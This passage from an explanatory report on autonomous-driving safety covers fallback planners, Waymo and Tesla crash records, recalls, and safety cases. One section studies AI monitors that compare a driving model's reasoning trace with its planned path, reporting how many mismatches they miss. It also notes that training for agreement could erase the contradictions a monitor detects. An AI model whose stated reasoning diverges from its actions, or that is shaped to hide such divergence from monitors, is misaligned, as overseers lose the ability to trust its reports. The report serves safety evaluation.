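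A rule-based planner can supply another path as well as check the policy's. Argus, a research system cited by Yu and colleagues, compares a policy's path with the predicted movements of nearby road users and hands control to a fallback controller when it detects a hazard. The handover needs its own tests because the two controllers may choose conflicting maneuvers. For example, if the policy starts to pass a van on the left and the fallback then tries to stop behind it, the car could end up across both lanes.

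When the system can't continue safely, it needs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, usually stopping in the lane or at the roadside. Braking gently at 2 m/s² from 50 km/h takes 6.9 seconds and 48 metres. Alpamayo's path extends only 6.4 seconds ahead, so the car couldn't complete that stop on its last stored path, even if the path remained safe. Braking at 3 m/s² takes 4.6 seconds and 32 metres, but gives drivers behind less time to react.

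A stop can also cause harm if the system misinterprets what has happened. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software did not recognise that she was underneath, so the taxi then pulled towards the roadside and dragged her about 6 metres.

Shared blind spots can cancel most of the benefit of a second system. Suppose a policy plans a dangerous path once every 100,000 kilometres and a checker misses 1% of dangerous paths. If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once every 10 million kilometres. But if 20% of the policy's failures have a cause that also makes the checker miss them, one gets through about every 480,000 kilometres. Reducing the checker's miss rate on the remaining failures from 1% to 0.1% raises that figure only to about 500,000. Different sensors would help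 more if they removed the common cause. Waymo uses radar alongside cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), partly because radar still works in heavy rain and fog, but a pedestrian behind a van can remain hidden from all three.

### Comparing the stated reason with the path

Another possible check is to compare the manoeuvre in a model's reasoning trace with its planned path. Yu and colleagues tested monitors that do this in a study released in August 2026 and later revised. They used their 100 hand-labelled Alpamayo 1.5 outputs with reliable traces, including the 26 mismatches.

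The simplest monitor uses fixed rules to match phrases with movements. The others give the trace and the path to a separate AI model, which rates how well they agree on a scale from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 triggers an alarm. The best version also gives the model the car's position relative to its lane, taken from a detailed map.

| Monitor | Mismatches caught, out of 26 | False alarms, out of 74 | Median time |
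|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 13 | 2 ms |
| Claude Opus 5.5, without lane position | 18 | 15 | not measured |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane position | 21 | 4 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with lane position | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Jev 1.14, with lane position | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

The most accurate monitor caught 81% of mismatches and raised false alarms on 5% of matching pairs. Jev, which gives a probability for each rating instead of writing text, is almost fast enough to check ten plans a second, but its false alarm rate is 30%. A car at 50 km/h would travel 52 metres before DeepSeek finished its check.

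A mismatch between the trace and the path is also an imperfect sign of danger. Nine of the 100 paths were unsafe, and seven of those contradicted their traces. The monitors given lane position flagged all seven, but the Opus version also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths. A two-second distance check flagged four unsafe paths and 33 safe ones, so comparing the trace with the path worked better in this small test.

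The other two unsafe paths agreed with their traces, as did five of the 15 unsafe paths in a separate set from hazardous scenes. Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss a pedestrian that both the trace and the path ignored, and Alpamayo-R1's consistency reward has the same limitation. Such shared errors can easily occur because the same model produces both outputs from the same images.

The real rate of such misses may be higher in a moving car, where no one would screen the traces. Here, people had already removed the 50 unreliable traces, which accompanied eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full collection. Training for agreement could also make the monitor less useful by removing the contradictions it detects. If training changes a correct warning to match a dangerous path, the path is still dangerous but the monitor has no contradiction to detect.

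### Missed hazards and needless braking

Yu and colleagues also varied the rating at which the monitor raises an alarm. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report for Opus with lane position.

| Alarm at a rating of | Mismatches caught, out of 26 | False alarms, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 1 or 2 | 21 | 4 |
| 1 to 3 | 25 | 17 |
| 1 to 4 | 26 | 51 |

Suppose a fleet performs 100,000 manoeuvres, ten of them dangerous, and the monitor checks each one once. Assume, generously, that every dangerous path contradicts its trace and that the rates in the table hold. Raising the alarm limit from 1 to 2 would catch about 5.4 more dangerous paths and cause about 4,050 more needless interventions. If one in ten missed dangerous paths injures someone, the change prevents 0.54 injuries, so it reduces injuries overall only if fewer than one in 7,500 needless interventions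 injures someone.

Raising the limit again, from 2 to 3, would catch only 1.5 more dangerous paths and add about 17,600 interventions. It would be worthwhile only if fewer than one in 114,000 of these interventions caused an injury. The right limit therefore depends on what the car does after an alarm. Emergency braking needs a strict limit because a driver behind might run into the car, but a loose one is acceptable if the car just saves the plan for engineers to review.

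The false alarm rate becomes a much bigger problem if the monitor checks every plan. At ten plans a second, a 5% rate would produce roughly one false alarm every two seconds. Ordinary driving should produce fewer, because Yu and colleagues selected their scenes for variety. But even a rate 1,000 times lower would produce about two false alarms an hour.

Waiting for two alarms in a row reduces false alarms. With a small Qwen model as the judge, it raised the share of correct alarms from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%. Waiting also delays the alarm by a tenth of a second when the system makes ten plans a second. The researchers tested recorded outputs without letting the alarms control a car, so they didn't measure whether any of these settings would prevent crashes.

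### Keeping a conventional system beside the learned one

The main reason to keep a conventional system is that engineers can write requirements for it and test it separately. They can test a collision check on thousands of paths with known outcomes, which they can't do for an unstated judgement inside a policy. The conventional system can also be much smaller than the policy, since it only has to recognise dangerous paths, not choose the best one.

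One argument against letting a rule-based planner override the learned policy is that the planner may misunderstand the unusual scenes for which developers adopted learned policies, such as a police officer's gestures or a temporary lane across a pavement. Suppose the two disagree 100 times and the policy is right in 99 of them. If the planner always overrides the policy, it corrects one mistake and makes 99 decisions worse. The developer also has to maintain two systems, provide computing power for both and test every handover between them.

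Giving the conventional system less authority reduces this problem. It could block paths that are likely to lead to a collision and let the policy choose among the rest. This still depends on good perception, and the car needs a safe way to stop if the system blocks every path.

Waymo considers its separate onboard checking layer essential for driverless operation. Because this layer also uses AI and techniques such as reinforcement learning, its independence depends partly on how much its training data and perception differ from those of the main system. NVIDIA's production software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA is closer to a conventional parallel system, with a classical safety stack running beside the end-to-end policy.

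With Alpamayo 2 Super, the learned model can also choose a manoeuvre such as "yield" while a classical planner calculates the path. Engineers can test that planner separately, but if the model chooses "continue" because it failed to detect a pedestrian, the planner may still carry out that wrong decision with a smooth path.

Tesla has gone furthest towards replacing conventional code with a neural network, and outsiders can't tell which safety checks remain separate from that network. In its supervised cars, the driver also watches the road, independently of the car's cameras and training data. A driverless version loses that protection, so Tesla would need to show either that other checks replace it or that the policy is safe enough without them.

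## Evidence from public roads

Recordings and simulators leave out part of what happens in traffic, so developers also have to test the finished car on public roads. They usually do this in four stages, with less human supervision at each stage.

### From silent running to driverless service

In silent running, or shadow mode, a human drives while the policy plans paths that never reach the steering or brakes, so its mistakes can't hurt anyone. Einride intends to start this way with Alpamayo. The policy uses the car's real cameras and computer, so engineers learn whether it plans fast enough. But silent running is an open-loop test, so the policy never has to recover from its own errors.

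In supervised driving, the policy controls the car and a human can take over. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* quotes an April 2025 Tesla post about a supervised ride-hailing service for employees, which had covered 15,000 miles. That is far enough to find common faults, but a clean record over that distance is almost no evidence about injuries. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four injury crashes per million miles, which is an average of only 0.06 per 15,000 miles.

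In the third stage, the developer removes the driver in a small area. Tesla began commercial service with a small number of Cybercabs in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). These cars have no permanent steering wheel or pedals. In the fourth stage, the developer gradually adds vehicles and places, as Tesla plans to do.

Expansion brings new driving conditions, so companies often return to an earlier stage of testing when they enter a new city. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's planned move into Madrid will start with human drivers who map the streets. None of the five cities in Waymo's crash statistics gets much snow, so those statistics don't justify skipping supervised testing in a city that does.

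| Stage | What should stop progress |
|---|---|
| Silent running | The policy plans to keep going where the human brakes for a person, or it takes too long to plan |
| Supervised driving | The driver prevents a likely injury, and engineers haven't yet found the cause and tested a fix |
| Driverless in a small area | The car causes a serious injury, keeps breaking the same traffic rule, or needs remote staff for an urgent decision |
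| Expansion | The injury rate exceeds the limit set in advance, or an update introduces a new kind of error |

### Why interventions per mile mislead

Developers often measure progress in supervised driving by how rarely the driver takes over, which treats every takeover alike. Suppose that in 10,000 miles, drivers take over from one policy ten times because it hesitates at junctions, and from another twice because it runs red lights. The second policy has a fifth as many takeovers but is much more dangerous. A developer can also lower the takeover rate by choosing easier roads or by telling drivers to wait longer before they step in.

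It is also hard to know which takeovers were necessary. In the van scene at 40 km/h on a dry road, braking has to start within 0.66 seconds of the pedestrian's appearance. A human needs roughly a second to notice that the policy hasn't reacted and press the pedal. A safety driver who waits to see what the policy does will therefore brake too late, so a careful one brakes before finding out what it would have done.

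After a human driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done in the next few seconds to estimate whether it would have hit someone. The result depends on the simulator, but the number of prevented collisions for each type of hazard is still more useful than a count of all takeovers.

### Which systems have a usable record

The driving systems most similar to a reasoning policy trained with reinforcement learning have the least public evidence about crashes. The table lists the most similar systems first, based on each company's description of its design.

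| System | Language reasoning or reinforcement learning | What is public | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Auto's VLA Driver | Both | Nearly one million users | Press report |
| Wayve | Humanlike reasoning | Claims about the design | Wayve |
| XPENG's VLA 2.0 | A VLA with the language step removed | Start of mass production | XPENG |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) | Some reasoning, of an unknown kind | Crash reports and complaints, without miles | Tesla and drivers, through NHTSA |
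| Waymo | Reinforcement learning and a VLM, with separate checks, maps and several sensor types | 271.3 million driverless miles, with crash rates | Waymo, partly from reports it must file with NHTSA |

There appears to be no public crash rate for Wayve, Li Auto or XPENG with a known mileage and a matched human benchmark. The number of users can't replace the mileage, because it doesn't show how far they drove with the system on. The American files on Tesla don't give a rate either, because they list incidents and the number of equipped cars but not the miles driven with FSD engaged.

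Waymo's newest figures run to the end of June 2026. El Español reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts the difference at 841 injury crashes and reports that crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

### How Waymo matches its human benchmark

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed version of this comparison in 2025, covering about 56 million driverless miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the study's main results, including 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo applies the same approach to later data on its safety page, which gives detailed counts for the 220.6 million miles it had driven by March 2026.

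The benchmark starts from police crash records and total miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on the types of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo then adjusts the benchmark for where in each city its cars drive. If human drivers had six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drove the same number of miles in each, their average would be four. If Waymo drove 80% of its miles downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the adjusted benchmark would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2, or 5.2 crashes per million miles.

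Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is 7.25 per million miles in San Francisco but 2.03 in Phoenix. Comparing a robotaxi company with a national average would therefore make it look better or worse depending on the cities where it operates.

The second problem is that companies and human drivers report different kinds of crashes. Waymo has had to report even minor contact to NHTSA, and in 41% of the collisions it reported, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites federal records of 797 Waymo crashes in six months. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so that is roughly eight crashes per million miles, 12 times its injury-crash rate. Comparing all these crashes with police records would be unfair to Waymo, because human drivers seldom report minor contact to the police.

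Waymo therefore compares injuries and airbag deployments. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police:

corrected rate = police-reported rate / (1 − 0.32)

The benchmark of 3.91 injury crashes per million miles to March 2026 thus corresponds to about 2.66 in police records. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 73% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate that, as Waymo acknowledges, may not fit its cities. But airbag-deployment crashes also fell by 82% without any such correction, so the correction can't explain most of the benefit.

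The benchmark still doesn't account for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide with each other. Police records have the same gap for human drivers, but robotaxis might cause such crashes more or less often.

Critics quoted by Infobae object that the human benchmark includes older cars, and say the comparison therefore mainly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect on today's roads. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but a city choosing between robotaxis and newer human-driven cars needs a benchmark based on newer cars.

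### Which harms are still too rare to judge

The ranges below come from applying the exact Poisson method for random events to Waymo's counts to March 2026. They don't include uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 863 | 156 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
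| Front-to-rear, with injury | 139 | 73 | 48% | 34 to 59% |
| Injured pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injured cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% | 69 to 93% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | 84% | 66 to 94% |
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82 to 99% |

Chance can't explain the difference for pedestrians and cyclists. The evidence on serious injuries has also become much stronger since the peer-reviewed study. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 13 serious-injury crashes in 56 million miles, so an 85% reduction implies about two for Waymo. With a count that small, the true reduction could have been from 44% to 98%.

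Front-to-rear crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and show the smallest improvement. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, even those in which another driver ran into a Waymo. Such crashes still matter for safety, because a policy that brakes unexpectedly can make them more likely.

Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence than they look. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but it had driven only 5.4 million miles there. Human drivers would have had 1.2 such crashes on average over that distance, so a fleet with the same crash rate would have none 29% of the time.

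Clubic notes that Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles for fatal crashes to be assessed separately. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 271 million miles without a death to show that it matches the US death rate for 2025. Pedestrian deaths are rarer, so a similar comparison for them would take even more miles.

The total also combines many versions of the software. The rates published for March and June imply roughly 25 injury crashes in the latest 51 million miles, or about 0.5 per million. That suggests performance hasn't worsened as the fleet has grown. But the benchmark rate also fell, so part of the improvement probably comes from driving on safer streets.

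### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, made its own comparison using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that researchers first removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then read each remaining report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash. Of the 736 crashes they reviewed, 22% met this standard, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

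TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is based on 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, and random variation in that count gives the 68% reduction a range of about 60 to 76%. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

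The two comparisons agree less well on individual cities. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. Both could be correct if Waymo's crashes there are mostly minor. In Austin, the Waymo rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small.

The IIHS study still relies on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies don't publish theirs, so the researchers couldn't calculate rates for Cruise, Zoox or anyone else. The judgement about what a reasonable person would report could also be wrong. Many drivers don't report such crashes to the police, which makes the human rate too low and biases the comparison against Waymo.

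### School buses and an update that changed old behaviour

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars began stopping for such buses and then driving on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA. The company's software already had a feature that moves the car when it blocks a bus or another priority vehicle. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus, so the car drove past.

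Neither change alone would have caused the problem. The older feature had worked without this fault until its input changed. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles in December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts because it believed the fix was enough.

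The fault led to 12 known citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. NHTSA estimated that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week, so this is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles. The fault would not have shown up in the crash rate, so developers also have to track serious traffic violations, even when nobody is hurt.

The fix did not end the violations. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes another on 19 December, by which time school-bus cameras in Austin had recorded at least 22 that school year. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to check whether the recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo told Reuters that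 it had improved the behaviour and had received no citations since March.

At least one later violation had a different immediate cause. On 12 January, a Waymo stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, hadn't yet determined the probable cause. Because a person was involved in this violation, a count of all violations after November can't show how often the corrected software failed on its own.

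The recall report uses the word "reasoned" for the software's decision to proceed. That is an ordinary way to describe a decision and isn't evidence that a language model made it. The question to remote staff doesn't establish this either, since software can fill in a question template. Waymo uses reinforcement learning and a VLM in developing its system, but the documents on school buses don't identify either as a cause.

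### Other failures on the road

Waymo issued two more recalls for unusual road conditions in 2026. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) covers 3,791 systems that could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers 3,871 systems that could enter a closed construction zone and continue at speed. Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain, tightening weather limits to address flooding and restricting freeway driving to address construction zones. Permanent fixes were still in development when NHTSA wrote its letters in May and June.

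Developers hope language reasoning will help in rare scenes like these. Neither letter gives a technical cause, so the letters don't establish whether a VLM was involved or, if one was, whether it detected the danger and other software ignored it.

In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in a scene much like the van example. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the preliminary findings. The child got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) and braked before hitting her, and she reported minor injuries. With braking at 8 m/s² and a response time of half a second, a car at that speed needs 7.4 metres to stop. A car that responds quickly can still hit a child who steps out closer than that, so investigators also have to ask whether a careful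 driver would have approached the queue more slowly.

The largest investigation into traffic violations by Teslas began in October 2025 and covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light. In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely before entering the junction, which makes it less likely that FSD had failed to detect the junction. Other reports describe cars entering lanes of oncoming traffic.

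Several red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there. A repeatable error at one junction is useful to engineers because they can test the new version there, but fixing it doesn't show that FSD now handles similar signals elsewhere. The document that opened the investigation relies partly on drivers' complaints, so its counts are allegations that NHTSA still has to check.

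The investigation also includes railway crossings. In *Letter to NHTSA on FSD and railroad crossings*, released by Senator Markey's office, a group of senators had asked for an investigation and for limits on where FSD may operate. The problem may have continued. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, reports a driver's account of version 14.3.7 failing to stop at an active crossing in August and nearly driving into a train. A failure rate can't be estimated from one account, but engineers can use it to reproduce the scene.

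A separate NHTSA investigation concerns how Tesla's FSD performs in glare, fog and dust. It began in 2024 after a Tesla with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian, and NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, it now covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either failed to detect that its cameras had poor visibility or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla updated the warning system, but this would have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led the company to report too few crashes.

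Tesla's robotaxis have a much shorter record. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports of speeding and no crashes among about 1,000 vehicles. It is a review of a petition that NHTSA may still reject.

None of these documents attributes a Tesla failure to language reasoning or reinforcement learning, and Tesla hasn't published enough about its design for outsiders to tell whether either was involved.

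### What drivers and remote staff hide

A crash rate for supervised driving measures the policy and its driver together. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous error every 50,000 miles and drivers correct 98% of these errors. The car then crashes once every 2.5 million miles, but without the driver it would crash every 50,000 miles. If drivers become less attentive and correct only 95% of the errors, the crash rate rises by a factor of 2.5 with the same software.

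Drivers' attention fades when a system drives well most of the time, because they have little to do. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes an October 2026 crash in California in which a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators haven't confirmed that FSD was on, so the crash isn't yet evidence for or against the software.

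Even an attentive driver may have too little time to intervene, so NHTSA is examining whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres leave drivers a chance to respond. If the car runs a red light without warning and crashes, a record that attributes the crash only to the driver omits a fault in the system.

Basic facts can be hard to obtain. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found their cases in heavily redacted federal records. Autopilot is an older and simpler system than FSD, so a list of fatal crashes that combines the two can't give a death rate for FSD.

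Waymo's driverless miles also include human help. In Austin, a car stopped correctly but then committed a violation because remote staff answered its request incorrectly. Correct answers may prevent violations in other cases. To measure how much the driving policy itself contributes to the safety record, a developer would have to log every request and what the car would have done without an answer, and publish the number of requests per mile with the crash rate.

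### What the record can say about reasoning policies

Waymo's results are strong evidence that a car whose driving depends largely on learned networks can injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same city streets. But Waymo achieved the 82% reduction by combining those networks with lidar, radar, maps, a separate checking layer and remote staff, so a developer can't assume the same reduction for a distilled Alpamayo model in a car with only cameras.

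Tesla's record doesn't show that camera-only or end-to-end driving is unsafe in general. Tesla drivers supervise FSD and use it on different roads from those Waymo's cars use. Millions of Teslas will also produce more complaints than 4,000 robotaxis, even if each car is equally safe.

The individual failures are more useful than the totals because any team with a reasoning policy can build test scenes from them, such as a school bus that loads children while traffic waits behind, or a red light that stays red after the car has stopped. The team can run each scene with reasoning on, with reasoning off and with edited reasoning traces.

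Public roads are a poor place to measure what reasoning adds. Suppose a fleet has r_1 injury crashes per million miles without reasoning and r_2 with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, the developer needs about

7.84·(r_1 + r_2) / (r_1 − r_2)²

million miles with each version. If reasoning cut the rate by a fifth, from 0.70 to 0.56, that would be about 500 million miles each. Waymo's whole fleet would need five years at its current pace, and the software would have to stay the same throughout.

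## Assembling the safety case and keeping it valid after updates

Simulated scenes, tests in unfamiliar conditions and road miles provide different kinds of evidence about a driving policy. Before a developer removes the driver, it has to combine this evidence into one argument, the safety case. It also has to revise that argument whenever the policy changes.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

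Lee and colleagues define the three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops at least 1 metre short of a pedestrian in its lane". Evidence establishes facts, for example that the car stopped in time in 3,000 simulated scenes. The argument is the reasoning that links those facts to the claim, in this case the reasons to believe that the simulated scenes resemble real streets. Teams can easily leave out the argument because it seems obvious to them, though it is often the weakest part of the case.

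A defeater is a stated reason why the argument might fail, such as "the simulated pedestrians never react to the car". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method makes defeaters part of the safety case. Chen and colleagues, who apply the method to end-to-end driving, write that developers must answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. Developers can also narrow the claim until the defeater no longer applies. Writing defeaters down is useful because a team that has spent years on a policy may look only for evidence that supports it.

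### A small case for yielding to pedestrians

One claim in the safety case might be that the car yields to pedestrians within the operational design domain described earlier, which covers lit roads up to 50 km/h in wet or dry conditions but excludes snow.

"Yields" is too vague to test, so the team replaces it with the measurable claim that the car injures pedestrians no more often than human drivers do on similar streets. Waymo's benchmark implies 81 crashes with an injured pedestrian in 220.6 million miles of human driving, or 0.37 per million miles. Suppose that someone steps out close in front of the car once every 1,000 miles (an invented figure). The claim then holds only if the car injures someone in at most one of every 2,700 such encounters.

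By the rule of three, showing this would take about 8,200 independent simulated scenes or about 8.2 million road miles, all without an injury. If a separate collision check blocks half of the policy's dangerous paths, half as many scenes would be enough. But the team would then have to show that the check blocks half, including when the van hides the pedestrian from both the policy and the check.

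| Part of the claim | Evidence | Defeater | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy brakes in time in ordinary conditions | Closed-loop scenes in a simulator that the developer didn't use for training | Simulated pedestrians only repeat recorded movements | Add pedestrians who react, and repeat some scenes on a test track with a dummy |
| It also does so in the hardest permitted conditions | The same scenes with glare, rain, dark clothing, an unfamiliar city and displaced starting positions | The team chose the conditions and may have missed a worse one | Search fleet logs for missing conditions and record the remaining risk |
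| A separate check blocks dangerous paths | Thousands of deliberately bad paths, run on the car's own computer | The check relies on the same cameras as the policy | Run the policy's real failures through the check and count how many it misses |
| The car injures no more pedestrians than human drivers do | Road miles driven by one software version | Safety drivers or remote staff prevented some injuries | Log every intervention and simulate what would have happened without it |
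| The car stops driving itself when conditions leave its domain | Trials in which snow starts or street lights fail | The car recognises the change too late | Make it slow down while it is still uncertain |

Test results can't resolve every defeater. If the system can take 0.3 seconds to respond, it can exceed the 0.24-second limit for the van scene on a wet road. The claim is then false for that scene, however well the policy does elsewhere, and the team has to change the car's speed, its computer or its operational design domain.

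Reasoning traces can help the team build this case. Engineers can search the logs for traces that mention pedestrians and turn the matching scenes into tests. They can also use a mismatch between trace and path as an alarm, if they have measured how many mismatches the alarm misses. After a crash, they can use the trace to help decide what to change in a replay.

However, the trace can't serve as evidence that the car braked because of the pedestrian, even when it agrees with the path. A team can check whether its safety case relies on such evidence by deleting every trace from the case. If a claim then lacks enough support, the case depends on the traces being faithful and needs a separate claim that they are. Supporting that claim would require tests that erase pedestrians from the input and edit traces, run on the exact model version in the car. Alpamayo 1.5 would have weak support for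 this claim, because deleting its trace barely changes its path.

### Safety-case patterns from SimLingo

Two published attempts come close to a safety case for a reasoning policy. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues presented RAISE, a method for building safety cases for driving systems that accept spoken or written instructions, and used SimLingo as the example. RAISE starts from their hazard analysis and fills in reusable diagrams, called patterns, that split a claim into smaller ones.

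One pattern is used to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, with a separate goal for each situation, such as being at a junction or reversing. The other is used to argue that the car accepts safe instructions. A safety case needs both, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the rejection pattern. In the hazard analysis, Yu and colleagues rate the risk of obeying a dangerous instruction but not of refusing a safe one, which they treat as non-hazardous. That seems wrong in some situations. If a passenger shouts "stop" because a child has run behind the car, refusing could be fatal.

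The paper evaluates its method by building part of a safety case for SimLingo. The top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use, but the stated context is the CARLA simulator, so the claim doesn't cover public roads. The paper reports no independent assessor's review and no new driving tests. For each lowest-level goal, the method searches the system's documents for supporting evidence, but it has no step for finding evidence against the goal.

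Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous or malicious instructions, contradictory perception, uncertainty and explainability to future work. Their patterns would therefore supply only one branch of the argument for the pedestrian claim, the branch about a passenger who tells the car to keep going. The team would still have to argue that the car detects the pedestrian and brakes in time when nobody gives an instruction.

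### Assurance 2.0 for an end-to-end system

The framework that Chen and colleagues published in October 2025 covers far more of the development process. It divides the top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, into requirements, testing and the period after release. These three parts contain 15 stages in total, such as test planning and incident handling. For each stage, the developer argues that the people, tools, methods, materials and organisation are suitable, and that it has measured each of these five properly. That makes at least 150 smaller cases, ten for each stage.

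Chen and colleagues applied the framework to AV2.0, Wayve's end-to-end system, and published three samples, which cover the documents behind the requirements, the staff who run the tests, and the methods for monitoring cars after release. In the staffing sample, the evidence is each person's CV, which an assessor checks against criteria for qualifications and experience. In the monitoring sample, the evidence is a set of documented procedures, which an auditor checks.

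The samples contain no driving results. Test results belong in a part of the framework that the paper doesn't fill in, so readers can't tell how a collision rate would support or weaken the top claim. The printed tables also have no column for defeaters, although defeaters are one of the main additions in Assurance 2.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are qualitative and can't support an argument from complex evidence.

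The framework is probably most useful as a checklist for finding gaps, such as a simulator nobody has reviewed or regression tests nobody is responsible for. But a company could have qualified staff and approved procedures for all 15 stages and still release a policy that brakes too late, so the team still has to judge how many scenes are enough, which defeaters matter and how much to rely on simulator results.

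### What retraining does to the evidence

Lee and colleagues note that a traditional safety case stays largely stable until the next design change. Retraining a driving policy, however, can change its behaviour in any situation. If a developer increases the reward for progress because the car hesitates at junctions, the new policy may also pass parked vans faster, which nobody intended. New training data or a new student model can have similar side effects.

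Lee and colleagues also warn about models that an outside company can update without the system owner's agreement. This is less of a problem for a carmaker that downloads Alpamayo, because it can keep a fixed copy of the model's parameters. If the car sends requests to an online language model, the safety case needs a guarantee that the supplier won't replace the model without notice.

The hazard list and the requirements usually survive retraining, as do the tests of an unchanged collision check. The old miles count towards the new policy only if the team can limit how much harm the changes might add:

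new injury rate ≤ old injury rate + n·d·h

Here n is the number of close pedestrian encounters per million miles, d is the share in which the new version drives differently, and h is the share of those differences that cause an injury. With n = 1,000 and d = 1%, the new version drives differently in ten encounters per million miles. If the team allows the update to add 0.037 injuries per million miles, a tenth of the human benchmark, at most one in 270 of those differences may cause an injury. To show this, the team would need about 820 changed scenes without an injury, and would have to search about 82,000 scenes to find that many.

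This lets the team first compare the two versions' planned paths on recorded scenes, which is quick, and then simulate only the scenes where the paths differ. The original Alpamayo software was reported to take nearly four minutes per scene in AlpaSim. At that rate, one machine would need about 52 hours to simulate 820 scenes and more than 200 days to simulate all 82,000.

This shortcut can miss small steering errors that grow over time, so the team should also simulate a random sample of the scenes in which the paths seemed unchanged. For a policy such as Alpamayo, whose decoder starts from random noise, the team also needs to compare repeated runs of the old version to find out how often the paths differ without an update.

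### Comparing the old and new versions

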